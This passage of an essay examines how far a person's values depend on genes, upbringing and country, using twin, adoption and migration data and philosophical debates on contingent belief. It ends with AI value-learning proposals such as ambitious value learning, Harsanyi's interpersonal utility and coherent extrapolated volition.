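If national averages follow a bell curve, shares of 6% and 26% imply that two random countries differ on average by about 0.29 and 0.67 standard deviations, respectively. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, recommend converting such differences into the percentage of answers that two groups have in common. The two countries' answers would overlap by about 89% in the first case and 74% in the second.

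Countries differ more on some attitudes than on most broad values. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) analysed how 87,882 adults in 59 countries answered the same questions in the World Values Survey. On average, country accounted for 31% of the variance on questions about sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 13% on the economy and 11% on trust. It accounted for less than 10% on which qualities children should learn, and for no more than half on any single question. These figures don't show why countries differ, and some of the variance between countries may come from differences in wealth or education rather than culture.

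Other researchers give nations a much larger role. *On "Nationology"*, which the World Values Survey summarises on its website, finds that nations capture most of the variation in cultural values once people are averaged into towns and regions. This is compatible with the smaller figures, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose countries account for 10% of the variance in some value, towns within a country for 3%, and individuals within a town for 87%. In averages of 100 people per town, the individual part shrinks to 0.87, so countries account for 72% of the remaining variance (10 / 13.87). The 72% is useful for predicting what a town is like, but the 10% is the relevant figure for asking what one woman would have valued elsewhere.

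### Genes, home and country for each kind of value

The next table compares eight kinds of value, attitude and affiliation. The percentages for genes and home are shares of the differences among people within one country, while those for country are shares of the differences among people in many countries, so they can't be added together. The last column gives correlations between successive surveys of the same people. It includes results from *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, in which the correlation for conservation among German adults rose from 0.46 between the first two surveys, when they were in their twenties, to 0.72 between the last two, when they were in their forties. A dash means none of these studies provides a usable result.

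| | Genes | Home | Country | Change after a move | Adult stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad value priorities | 23–26% on average | 6–8% on average | 6–26% | Modest; some within 18 months | 0.43–0.77 |
| Religiousness | 40–50% | 22–37% in young adults | 26% | About half the gap left after ten years | Some lasting change in churchgoing |
| Religious affiliation | Hardly any, in teenagers | Large, in teenagers | – | – | – |
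| Ideology | More than the home, in twin studies | Small in twin studies, large among Minnesota adoptees | – | Slow, over generations | Lasting change mostly before 30 |
| Party | Modest for which party, strong for loyalty to it | Large | – | – | More lasting change than in ideology |
| Egalitarianism | Some influence | Large in Minnesota, not significant in Germany | 13% (economic questions) | Average gap on redistribution closed in 5–10 years | – |
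| Sexual and gender attitudes | 24% for abortion, American women | 38–44% for gay rights and abortion, American women | 31% (sexuality) | No significant change on gay rights before 20 years | Gender views mostly settled; lasting change on gay rights |
| Trust | – | – | 11% | About half the gap left after ten years | Lasting change mostly before 30 |

Only three rows are complete, and their figures come from different people who answered different questions. The rows for party and religious affiliation are hard to complete even in principle. A Swede who moves to Canada can't keep voting for the Swedish Social Democrats, so researchers would have to decide which Canadian party counts as the same choice.

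Where there is enough evidence to compare, the attitudes that differ most between countries, those on sexuality and religion, seem to change slowly after a move. This may be because many of an immigrant's friends and fellow worshippers come from the same place and still hold the views common there. Another possible explanation is that a country influences such attitudes mainly while people are growing up, but American adults changed their views on gay rights within a few years when the country around them was changing.

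A value can be highly contingent even if the home has little effect on it. For broad values, genes and home together account for only about 30 to 35% of the differences among people in one country. The rest is E, which, apart from measurement error, consists of things that might well have gone differently.

### How far one genome's values could vary

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much a person's values would vary across the lives she could have led with the same genes. Let K be the variance between countries, in units that make the variance inside one country 1. Two lives with the same genes but independent circumstances then resemble each other as follows:

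correlation between two lives = A / (A + C + E + K)

standard deviation across lives = √(C + E + K)

If both lives are in the same country, K is zero. With A = 0.40, C = 0.05 and E = 0.55, the correlation is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.77 (√0.60), compared with 1 for the whole population. One woman's possible lives in her own country would therefore differ about three-quarters as much as her compatriots do. How the 0.60 is divided between C and E doesn't matter, because another life would change both.

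Now suppose the other lives could be in any country. If national averages had a standard deviation of 0.8, K would be 0.64, the correlation would fall to 0.24 (0.40 / 1.64) and the standard deviation would rise to 1.11 (√1.24). But country would then account for 39% of all variance, well above the figures for Schwartz's values. A country share of s corresponds to K = s / (1 − s), so Smith and Bond's range of 6 to 26% gives a K between 0.06 and 0.35.

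Measurement error, which counts towards E, also inflates the spread. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.77, the figure for the longer version of Schwartz's scale, then error makes up 0.23 of the variance inside a country. Removing it leaves a variance of 0.77, and the genetic part is still 0.40.

| Where the other lives are | Country's share of variance | Correlation | Standard deviation | Correlation without error | Standard deviation without error |
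|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same country | – | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Any country, low estimate | 6% | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Any country, high estimate | 26% | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Any country, illustrative | 39% | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

With real figures for values, moving the other lives abroad adds between 0.04 and 0.21 to the standard deviation. Correcting for measurement error can change it as much. If the reliability were only 0.57, as in the short version of the scale, the correlation between two lives in the same country would be 0.70 and the standard deviation would be 0.41.

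It is also debatable whether every real difference should count. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people for up to 11 years and found that differences between people made up 45% (for hedonism) to 59% (for conformity) of the variance. The rest was variation within each person, from error, passing moods and real change. If only about half the variance is lasting and genes account for 0.40 of the total, two lives in one country would be very similar in their lasting values, with a correlation of about 0.8. That estimate is too high because it leaves out lasting changes, and someone who came to care about equality at thirty and never stopped has surely changed in a way that matters.

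The result depends just as much on the 0.40 for genes, which is higher than most estimates for Schwartz's values. If the Australian average of 0.23 is used instead, with no correction for error, two lives in one country would correlate at 0.23 and have a standard deviation of 0.88.

The formulas make several other assumptions:

- Genes have the same effect everywhere. If the genes that make someone devout in Poland make her a committed socialist in Sweden, her lives in different countries will be less alike than the table implies.
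- Genes, home and other circumstances add up, and people's genes don't influence which country they live in. All of K comes from circumstances rather than from genetic differences between populations.
- The lives separate at the start. A life that branched off at thirty would share the same childhood, so it would usually be much more like the actual one.
- The other lives take place at about the same time. None of the figures includes what the woman would have valued if she had been born in 1850.

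The formulas also treat every country in the data as equally likely, which is their least realistic assumption. A woman born in Sweden to Swedish parents could easily have had other teachers, friends and jobs, but she would have grown up in Pakistan only if something unusual had happened. Suppose 19 in 20 of her possible lives are in her own country, which has average values, and one in 20 is in a country picked at random. Even with the high estimate of K, the standard deviation rises only from 0.77 to 0.79. Differences between countries strongly affect what she would have valued abroad, but they add little to the overall spread unless many of her possible lives are abroad.

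### Why the figures don't reveal anyone's other lives

A standard deviation of 0.77 is an average over many genomes, and it may not be right for any particular one. Suppose 40% of people would hold some value equally strongly in every life, while genes have no influence on how strongly the other 60% hold it. Identical twins raised apart would still correlate at 0.40, as they would if everyone's values were moderately changeable. The true standard deviation would be zero for the first group and 1 for the second, and a woman couldn't tell from the correlation which group she belonged to.

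A person's score is also weak evidence of what she would score in another life. The 0.77 measures the spread around her average across all her possible lives in one country, but nobody knows that average, and most people's only evidence of it is the one life they led. If a woman scores one standard deviation above her country's average on security, the best guess for another life there is 0.40 above it, with a standard deviation of 0.92 (√(1 − 0.40²)). She would be above the country's average in about two out of three such lives. The standard deviation is only 8% smaller than it would be if we knew only her country.

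Her DNA wouldn't help much at present. *Heritability* quotes Turkheimer's estimate that polygenic scores account for less than 5% of the variance in most behavioural traits, such as personality. Her own account of her upbringing wouldn't help much either. Byrnes objects when people say they are liberal because they grew up in a liberal household, or because they grew up in a conservative one and rebelled. He thinks they should say "I don't know the counterfactual", since such stories ignore genes and are easy to make up afterwards.

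An identical twin raised apart is the closest evidence a person can have of how they might have turned out with a different upbringing, but it improves the forecast only a little. If the woman had such a twin in the same country and knew both their scores, the standard deviation of her forecast for her score in a third life would fall only from 0.92 to 0.88. Jack Yufe could see how Oskar had turned out in Germany, but that was only one of the lives their genes could have led to, and it might have been an unusual one.

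## Whether a value's dependence on upbringing counts against it

Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr each realised that he would have held the other's opinions if he had grown up in the other's place. That doesn't prove either of them wrong, but many people find such a discovery unsettling, and John Stuart Mill thought they should. He pointed out in *On Liberty* that the accidents that make a man an Anglican in London would have given him a different religion in Peking. Philosophers disagree about whether learning this should make the man less confident in his religion.

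### Cohen's puzzle

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen set out the problem in the first chapter of *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). Cohen grew up in a political working-class family in Montreal and, according to New Left Review, studied a "History of the Class Struggle" in Yiddish at primary school. He remained a radical egalitarian as an adult. He thought that he might well have been less radical if he had grown up in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of the city, and that the case for less radical views was no worse than the case for his own.

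His argument, which Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, quotes in full, goes roughly as follows:

1. It is irrational to believe something in preference to a rival view if you know you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view.
3. Many people who keep the beliefs they grew up with know, or would soon admit, that they hold them because of their upbringing and not because their grounds are better.
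4. So those beliefs are irrational.

Cohen objects to a belief's dependence on upbringing only when the grounds for opposing beliefs look equally good. His objection doesn't apply to someone whose parents taught her that the earth is round, because she has better grounds than someone taught that it is flat. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, and he asked other philosophers to find the mistake.

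Cohen's guess about how he would have turned out in another part of Montreal is plausible but uncertain. The Minnesota adoption study and the German twin study give conflicting estimates of how much parents influence attitudes to equality, and Cohen would have inherited the same genes from his parents wherever in the city he grew up.

To see what each reply to Cohen implies, suppose that a woman's genes are the main reason she thinks it important to follow rules, and that how her parents raised her is the main reason she holds unborn life sacred. The twin studies loosely support this contrast between conformity and attitudes to abortion. Real values have more mixed causes, and nobody could establish those causes for one person.

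Cohen's third premise is only about upbringing, so it covers her belief about unborn life but not her attachment to rules. His first two premises are not limited to upbringing. If she admits that she cares more about rules than her easygoing sister does because of her temperament rather than better grounds, the same conclusion follows.

Boot replies that the third premise is false of people who have thought about their beliefs, because they think their grounds are better, even if they can't prove it. He also distinguishes what first caused a belief from what sustains it now. Upbringing may have made the woman hold unborn life sacred at ten, but if she has since considered the opposing arguments and found them weak, her reasons now sustain the belief. Reflection sometimes overturns an inherited belief, as when David Hume gave up his Presbyterianism.

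This is a good answer to Cohen's wording, but it assumes reflection is a fairly independent check. Lasting changes of mind were uncommon in the American panels, so either most people's first opinions were sound or reflection mostly confirms whatever they started with. Boot himself accepts that upbringing also influences how people reflect, and he concludes that holding such a belief without any doubt is irrational.

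### Disagreement with other people and other selves

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a cause of a belief from a ground for it. In his example, he believes a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of the belief and a ground for it, but an upbringing can cause a belief without being a ground for it. White argues that learning that a belief has such a cause adds little to ordinary evidence that one has made an error or that other people disagree.

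His main example is another of Cohen's beliefs. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. Philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and found it disturbing that he probably did so because he had gone to Oxford. White thinks Cohen should be troubled instead that equally able philosophers disagree with him, which he could know without asking where his own belief came from.

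If White is right, the origins of the woman's two values hardly matter. Thoughtful people disagree with her about rules and about unborn life, and she should take both disagreements equally seriously.

But contingency can be worrying even when nobody actually disagrees. Suppose Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen knew that any it admitted would come to reject the distinction. White agrees that this should lower Cohen's confidence, but thinks the worry is still about disagreement. Mogensen (2016) defends a similar view at length in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, arguing that the contingency of a belief undermines it, if it ever does, because disagreement undermines it.

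A belief's contingency isn't always a reason to doubt it. Mogensen gives the example of a man who eats too much spaghetti, can't sleep, goes for a walk and discovers that the corner shop is still open at one in the morning. Had he liked spaghetti less, he would still think it closed at midnight. This gives him no reason to doubt what he saw, because he would have stayed in bed and missed the evidence. But if Cohen had gone to Harvard, he would have read the same articles and been just as intelligent, so he can't attribute the difference in belief to better evidence or intelligence.

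Someone could disagree about anything, so the mere possibility of disagreement can't count for much. Mogensen gives it weight when the disagreement is absent for an arbitrary reason. If a dictator had killed everyone who rejected the official religion, the survivors' agreement would be no evidence that the religion was true. Chance likewise explains why the woman never meets a version of herself who grew up in another family. Oskar was about as close as anyone could be to a version of Jack who had grown up in another family.

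On this approach, her belief about unborn life looks more vulnerable than her attachment to rules, because her other selves would share her genes but not her parents. But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Even a heritable value would vary a good deal among selves with the same genes, so many of them would disagree with her about rules too.

### Independent evidence of a mistake

Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that disagreement and suspicious origins are two kinds of evidence of error, and that neither reduces to the other. She imagines an experiment in which people read data on pet therapy for sick elderly patients. The data convince you that pet therapy works. Then the researchers tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data, and they won't say which half. You can't reasonably infer that you were in the unaffected half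 from the fact that you reached the right conclusion, because that assumes the belief in question is true.

Her principle is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. Cohen took Oxford and Harvard to be equally good places to learn philosophy. Since they produced opposite beliefs, at least one was misleading its students. He had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have been less confident. He might have had such a reason if he had known that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction, W. V. Quine, was exceptionally charismatic and that his own teachers were dull.

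How much confidence should fall depends on how strong the influence is. Suppose a question has a right answer, yes or no, and homes teach the right one half the time. A share h of people simply keep the answer they learned at home. The others think it through and get it right 70% of the time. For someone who agrees with her parents:

probability that she is right = (h + 0.7 × (1 − h)) / (1 + h)

If nobody just keeps what they learned (h = 0), someone who shares her parents' answer has a 70% chance of being right. That chance falls to 57% if half of people just keep what they learned, and to 51% if nine in ten do. Someone who has rejected her parents' answer has a 70% chance of being right whatever h is, as long as nobody rejects an answer just to defy their parents.

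The same calculation works for genes if we replace the answer a home teaches with the answer a temperament favours. Vavova counts genetic influences among those that have nothing to do with whether a belief is true. So if temperaments are no better than homes at leading people to true beliefs, the woman's view that people ought to follow rules is as open to doubt as her view of unborn life.

Vavova avoids a stricter principle, which would require people to revise any belief unless they have independent reason to think themselves reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once. But her own principle has the awkward result that a value on which all of a person's others depend is safer from this kind of doubt than a minor one, although the person's parents may have influenced both equally. The woman can ask whether her parents were good guides on unborn life by considering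 their honesty, or how they treated people. If she set aside everything they taught her about right and wrong, she would have nothing left to judge them by, and the principle wouldn't apply.

Some philosophers reply that the same evidence can justify more than one conclusion. Two jurors may reasonably reach different verdicts, so it needn't matter that Cohen could have reached a different view. Vavova answers that a person can still fail to meet her own standards of reasoning. If the woman accepts poor arguments about unborn life that she would reject on any other subject, her upbringing may explain why, and her belief is suspect even if other people could hold it rationally.

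In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes grey cases, in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. He argues that learning this can still give a person reason to act. An obvious first step would be to read the best arguments on the other side.

### If there are no independent moral facts

These arguments depend on the premise that moral beliefs can be mistaken. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. On that view, the woman's upbringing matters because it could have given her false moral beliefs, as a faulty instrument can give false readings.

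*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses a hypothetical pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia to illustrate the problem. Someone who discovers she has taken it loses her justification for the belief, even though she hasn't learned that it is false. The philosopher Sharon Street argued similarly in 2006 that natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched independent moral facts.

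Upbringing resembles the pill less than evolution does, because parents can respond to reasons. They may have thought hard about what to teach, or belong to a tradition that has corrected some of its mistakes. But different parents teach incompatible things, so they can't all be reliable.

Street herself concludes that there are no independent moral facts to miss. She defends constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual attitudes. Dale and Saad draw a comparison with etiquette, where nobody thinks that one country's rules of politeness are mistaken because other countries have different ones. If what the woman has reason to value depends on her own attitudes, a different upbringing would have changed both. Her other selves would then differ from her without either side being wrong, and it wouldn't matter whether her attitudes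 came from genes or parents.

Constructivism doesn't remove every worry. Suppose her parents lived through a famine and taught her that wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop this belief once she knew all the facts, because she really cares about nobody going hungry, she is mistaken by her own standards. Learning where the belief came from could help her notice the mistake. Dale and Saad also point out that constructivism is itself a claim that may be true or false regardless of anyone's attitudes. A philosopher who accepts it because of where she studied has the same problem as Cohen at Oxford.

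The view also reassures people who perhaps shouldn't be reassured. If Oskar had grown into a sincere and fully consistent Nazi, a constructivist who appealed only to Oskar's own attitudes would have trouble explaining what he had got wrong. Realists can explain it easily, but they then have to explain how anyone's upbringing could reveal the truth.

### Tastes and commitments

Holding some values involves no claim to truth, on any theory. A person who loves the sea because she grew up beside it doesn't need better grounds than someone who loves mountains. The political theorist Brian Barry, in a reply to Cohen that Boot quotes, imagines two people who see the same play and agree about its merits and faults but weigh them differently. Barry sees nothing irrational in that. Cohen answered that the suspicion remains if they attribute the difference to their backgrounds. His answer has some force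 if they are judging how good the play is, but none if they are only saying how much they enjoyed it.

People can hold many of Schwartz's values either as personal tastes or as claims about what everyone ought to do. If a woman follows rules because she feels uneasy otherwise, that is her temperament, and Cohen's argument doesn't apply to it. But if she thinks everyone ought to follow them, she is claiming something that others deny. Schwartz's portraits don't distinguish these two cases. The belief that unborn life is sacred is harder to hold merely as a taste, because it concerns what everyone owes to someone else.

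Dependence on upbringing or circumstance also doesn't count against most personal commitments. If a woman would have married someone else had she gone to another university, that is no reason for her to doubt her marriage. The same is true of her loyalty to a parish or a football club, but not of her belief in her church's creed, because she presumably takes the creed to be true.

### Values that adapt to circumstances

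Even a taste can have an objectionable history. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has unconsciously stopped wanting what she can't have. He thinks we can't justify a restriction by pointing out that the people under it no longer mind. He doesn't object when someone, such as a Stoic, deliberately learns to want less.

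Schwartz similarly proposes that people come to care less about values their circumstances keep them from pursuing. A woman who grew up with no chance to choose her work or her husband may therefore rate self-direction low, but her rating would be weak evidence that she is better off without choices.

Elster suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. A preference learned by trying two ways of life tends to last, while an adaptive preference reverses as the options change. Migration studies could use this test by following people who return home. If the Mizos who came back from the Gulf to their old circumstances lost their new attitudes, those attitudes were probably adaptations. Too few had returned for the trial to show whether this happened.

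The philosopher John Christman judges a value by the person's own view of its history. In his 1991 account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on that process clearly and without self-deception.

Many contingent values pass Christman's test. If the woman looks back on her religious childhood with gratitude, her belief about unborn life is her own, even though other parents would have given her a different one. If her parents had frightened her out of asking questions, her approval of her upbringing would count for much less. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because the standards she uses to judge her childhood come partly from it. The test addresses whether a value is hers, so her belief could pass it and still be wrong.

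### Whether genes are less arbitrary

People often treat a value that comes from their genes as more truly theirs than one that comes from their parents. One argument for this is that a person could have been raised by other parents, but couldn't have had other genes and still been the same person, and so couldn't have lacked their temperament. But Vavova points out that a belief can be open to doubt even if it was no accident, and even if the person would not otherwise have existed, so a temperament that someone had to have could still mislead them.

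A second argument is that a person would hold her more heritable values in more of the lives she could have had. This is some reason to see them as characteristic of her, but it isn't evidence that they are correct. If a hundred people with identical genes grew up in a hundred different homes and all thought that everyone should follow rules, we could infer that no particular home was responsible for the belief. But we couldn't count their agreement as a hundred independent judgments, because the same genes influenced them all.

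For a realist, genes may even be a worse source of values than upbringing, since parents can change what they teach when they hear a good argument. Some genetic influences could be exceptions. In the Minnesota families, siblings with higher polygenic scores for cognitive performance tended to be more socially liberal. If those genes helped people reason better about moral questions, their influence would be a reason to trust the resulting attitudes. But cognitive tests don't measure moral judgement, and the genes may have worked partly through what people picked up at university.

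That last possibility also weakens the contrast between genes and upbringing, since a heritable value can still depend on what a society offers. If the woman decided that she cared too much about rules, she wouldn't be obliged to keep the tendency because it was genetic, and she couldn't tell from its being genetic how hard it would be to change.

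## Proposals to learn values from lives a person did not live

A value-learning system that observes an adult only has evidence about the values she holds after living one particular life. If she can't tell how far to trust the values she was brought up with, the system's designers can't either. Several researchers have therefore considered using lives a person did not live as evidence, whether those lives are simulated, predicted or chosen. Nobody could carry out these proposals today, but they show what different people would count as someone's real values.

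Ambitious value learning aims to capture everything a person cares about. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes it as inferring an explicit utility function (a rule that scores how good each outcome is) from human behaviour, then having an AI maximise it. An AI with the right utility function could get people what they want better than they could themselves, whereas one that only imitated them could at best match them. Shah introduces the idea mainly to prepare the case against it, as he thinks it is difficult and probably the wrong aim.

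### Any setting, with false memories

Shah wants to define what an AI should do and sets aside the problem of building it, so the definition can rely on unlimited computing power and data, which nobody has. The data could include a person's behaviour in any simulated environment, however complex, with false memories of the life that led there. Without such data, a utility function learned in ordinary surroundings might fail in unfamiliar ones, a problem called distributional shift. For example, someone who has only seen a person shop and vote knows little about how that person would ration food in a famine.

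Giving her false memories of another life wouldn't necessarily reveal what she would have valued if she had lived it. The memories would change what she believes about her past, but her habits and reactions would still come from the childhood she really had, including the early years that nobody remembers. To show who she would have become if she had grown up in Pakistan, a simulation would have to start with her as a baby.

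Shah added the sentence about false memories after a reader, the computer engineer Wei Dai, asked in the comments whether the data came only from real situations. Dai then objected that someone with different experiences would end up "a different person with different values", so observing her in many simulated lives couldn't yield one complete and consistent utility function. The premise looks sound, since the woman's possible lives would probably differ a lot.

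Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now. The simulations would keep her real memories and add false ones from the present onwards, so everything she had experienced so far would count as part of her. But he also thought that Dai's objection, if correct, threatened much more than value learning. If values depend on experience in this way, there is no single true utility function to find, and any plan for an AI to maximise one faces a serious problem.

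Starting from the present reduces the problem because adults' values change slowly. If her values now correlate at 0.87 with her values a few years later, as in the earlier example, the error in a forecast from her present values has a standard deviation of about 0.49. For a life that separated from hers at birth, a correlation of 0.52 gives about 0.85. Both correlations exclude measurement error. But the 0.87 describes a few years of ordinary life, while the simulations could last for decades and include things that hardly anyone goes through.

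Another commenter, Lukas, found it obvious that he would have had different values if he had read certain writers in a different order, and was content to start from his present self. But he worried that his values might still be unsettled from now on. Shah agreed that they might, since a person who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments could end up with different goals from someone who hears only the other. Lukas hoped that the order of arguments would rarely decide whether something he now considers very important stayed important.

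### Learning only from lives she would choose

Dai thought the situation might not be hopeless, and proposed that an AI learn a person's values in two stages. The AI would first learn how the person wants her life to go while she works out what she values. She might want a safe place to think, people to talk to, and help with philosophical questions, without anything pushing her hard towards a particular answer. The AI would then work out a distribution of future lives that fit those wishes, and learn her full utility function only from those lives.

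Shah pointed out that this assumes people can be mistaken in everything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind but could still be wrong. For example, someone might ask for freedom from an AI's influence when she would be better off hearing its arguments. Dai agreed and said he wanted protection from manipulation only because he didn't know how to safely let an AI argue with him about his values. They agreed that the method wouldn't find the true utility function, though Shah thought it might come close enough for a very good future.

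The woman's upbringing also affects which futures she would choose. If her parents frightened her out of asking questions, she might choose a life in which nobody asked any, and the second stage would then confirm what her parents taught her. A woman who had learned to enjoy argument would choose differently and might change her mind about a great deal. Dai's method filters out futures that a person would reject, but it has no filter for the past that formed her preferences.

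An AI that helped people towards their chosen futures would also influence what they came to value. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Dai's ban on strong pressure partly guards against illegitimate changes. It does less to protect legitimate ones, because a person can ask for a future so comfortable that nothing in it would lead her to reconsider her values.

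### Inferring the distribution itself

David Manheim, another participant in the exchange, disagreed that the whole approach was doomed. He began with the economist Robin Hanson's work on when people who reason correctly should reach the same beliefs. Shah replied that this work concerns beliefs, and that rationality doesn't constrain what people ultimately value. Manheim then speculated, more modestly, that if people's basic values start out from a known distribution and experience changes them in understandable ways, researchers should be able to infer the distribution of people's values, even though each person's values change.

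That would be a distribution over people, and it would be wider than the range of values one woman might have had because it would include differences due to genes. But if researchers understood how experience changes values, they could also estimate her own range by keeping her genes fixed and varying her experiences.

Adoption and migration studies are a long way from predicting what values a particular person would have held in a different life, because they have mostly not identified the experiences that make people's broad values differ. But estimating a distribution of values requires less information than forecasting one person's, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

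Manheim also conceded that a distribution of values doesn't determine what an AI should do when those values conflict, since nobody can satisfy opposite preferences or give everyone the largest share of something scarce. The best answer he knew was the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that the world could improve enormously by the standards of every value system at once. Shah wasn't persuaded that this met the original aim, because by a true utility function he meant a single function whose maximum is the best outcome, and large gains for everyone can fall well short of that.

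### A function that is the same for everyone

The economist John Harsanyi had already considered how to describe different people's values with one function, though for another purpose. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. To answer, he needs to compare the satisfaction of people with different tastes. He writes the utility that person i gets from situation A as

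Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics, produced by genes, education and life experience, that make i's tastes differ from other people's. V stands for the psychological laws that turn those characteristics into preferences. V is the same for everyone because R contains every difference between people. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and can only use our own imperfect estimates of it.

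V is close to what Manheim would need. If we held the woman's genes fixed and varied the rest of R, V would give her preferences after any upbringing. But some economists have used the same reasoning to draw the stronger conclusion that everyone shares a single set of preferences, once we count personal characteristics among the things people have preferences about. Serge-Christophe Kolm called this shared ranking a "fundamental preference". Everyone would agree, for example, on whether being a devout woman in a village is preferable to being a secular one in a city.

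Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake, and attributes the same mistake to Harsanyi. He accepts that one function could describe how everyone's preferences arise, but denies that it represents preferences everyone shares. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on age in years (t):

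U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60, but that doesn't mean the person would like to be older. Dividing U by t/100 gives a second function that ranks every mix of comfort and excitement in the same order at each age, but its value falls from 9.63 to 6.55. Age is a cause of the preferences here, and neither function measures whether the person likes ageing.

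Value learning runs into this difficulty when upbringing varies instead of age. Suppose the woman would give comfort a weight of 0.2 and excitement 0.8 after one upbringing, and the reverse after another. Averaging the two versions of U gives both a weight of 0.5. Averaging the two versions of the second function gives comfort 0.32 and excitement 0.68, although that function describes the same preferences as U in each life. Her behaviour can't show which average is right, because it reveals only what she prefers within each life.

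Shah's definition allows a utility function that takes account of her history, but this wouldn't solve the problem. The function could record that she values tradition after a devout childhood and novelty after a freer one. An AI that maximised it over whole lives, however, might arrange devout childhoods only because the function happened to assign larger numbers to those lives.

She also can't settle the matter by imagining both lives and asking which she would rather have. Broome prefers being an academic to being a financial adviser because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't care as much about knowledge if he were a financial adviser, and he expects financial advisers to have the opposite preference, but thinking about what caused his values doesn't stop him from judging by them.

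Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, also reject the claim that all rational and fully informed people would share such preferences, at least on the usual understanding of those terms. They think preferences about being someone else make sense, since it is good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. But if Emily disagrees with John, someone has to combine their rankings.

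Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that Harsanyi's proposal ignores the limits of personal identity, a stricter version of Dai's worry about becoming a different person. The objection applies with less force to adoption cases, because the Korean-born twin who grew up in America could easily have grown up in Seoul, whereas John could never have been Queen Victoria.

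Harsanyi's idea could work in another form if V measured something like happiness, and happiness were all that made a life good. V could then rank lives regardless of what anyone preferred. Broome suspects that the idea's defenders tacitly assume this. But an AI that used V this way would be acting on a theory of what is good for the woman, not learning her values.

### Growing up farther together

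Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, Fred wants box B. For harder questions, the AI would start from a detailed model of Fred's present mind and predict how it would develop. The prediction would include his dealings with other people, because Yudkowsky has little interest in what Fred would become in isolation.

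Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in the result of extrapolating a person's wishes. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Extrapolation can reduce spread, as when someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. It can also increase spread if he hasn't decided what kind of person he wants to be. Where spread is large, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide.

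Spread, in this sense, covers the futures that could follow from the woman as she is now, so her other possible childhoods don't add to it. Her actual childhood would matter less only if people with very different childhoods came to agree as they learned more and grew up farther together.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, considers what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built such an AI. If they had told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, they would have imposed that value on everyone after them. Extrapolation would have let them correct the value as they learned facts, heard arguments and understood themselves better. Where people still wouldn't agree, Arbital advises the AI not to intervene, so it should stop anything from killing everyone but leave choices such as pizza toppings to individuals.

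It is uncertain how much people would agree on. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives leaded petrol as a case where facts were enough to bring agreement. Legislators with different outlooks could agree to act once it became clear that lead was damaging children's brains. But the essay also traces the end of most slavery partly to the Christian belief that God made all human beings, and suggests that people might not have come to value everyone equally if their culture had developed differently. According to the essay, even people who knew everything would probably not agree completely.

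The descendants of immigrants to America offer a rough comparison, since their families actually did grow up together for several generations. By the fourth generation, their attitudes to cooperation had usually moved much closer to the American norm, but their attitudes to government had done so less often. Even where they came to agree, this isn't clearly a sign of better judgement, because a minority can benefit from adopting the majority's attitudes. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolation to leave out social influences that people wouldn't want included, but a person's view of which ones to leave out may itself depend on how her parents raised her.

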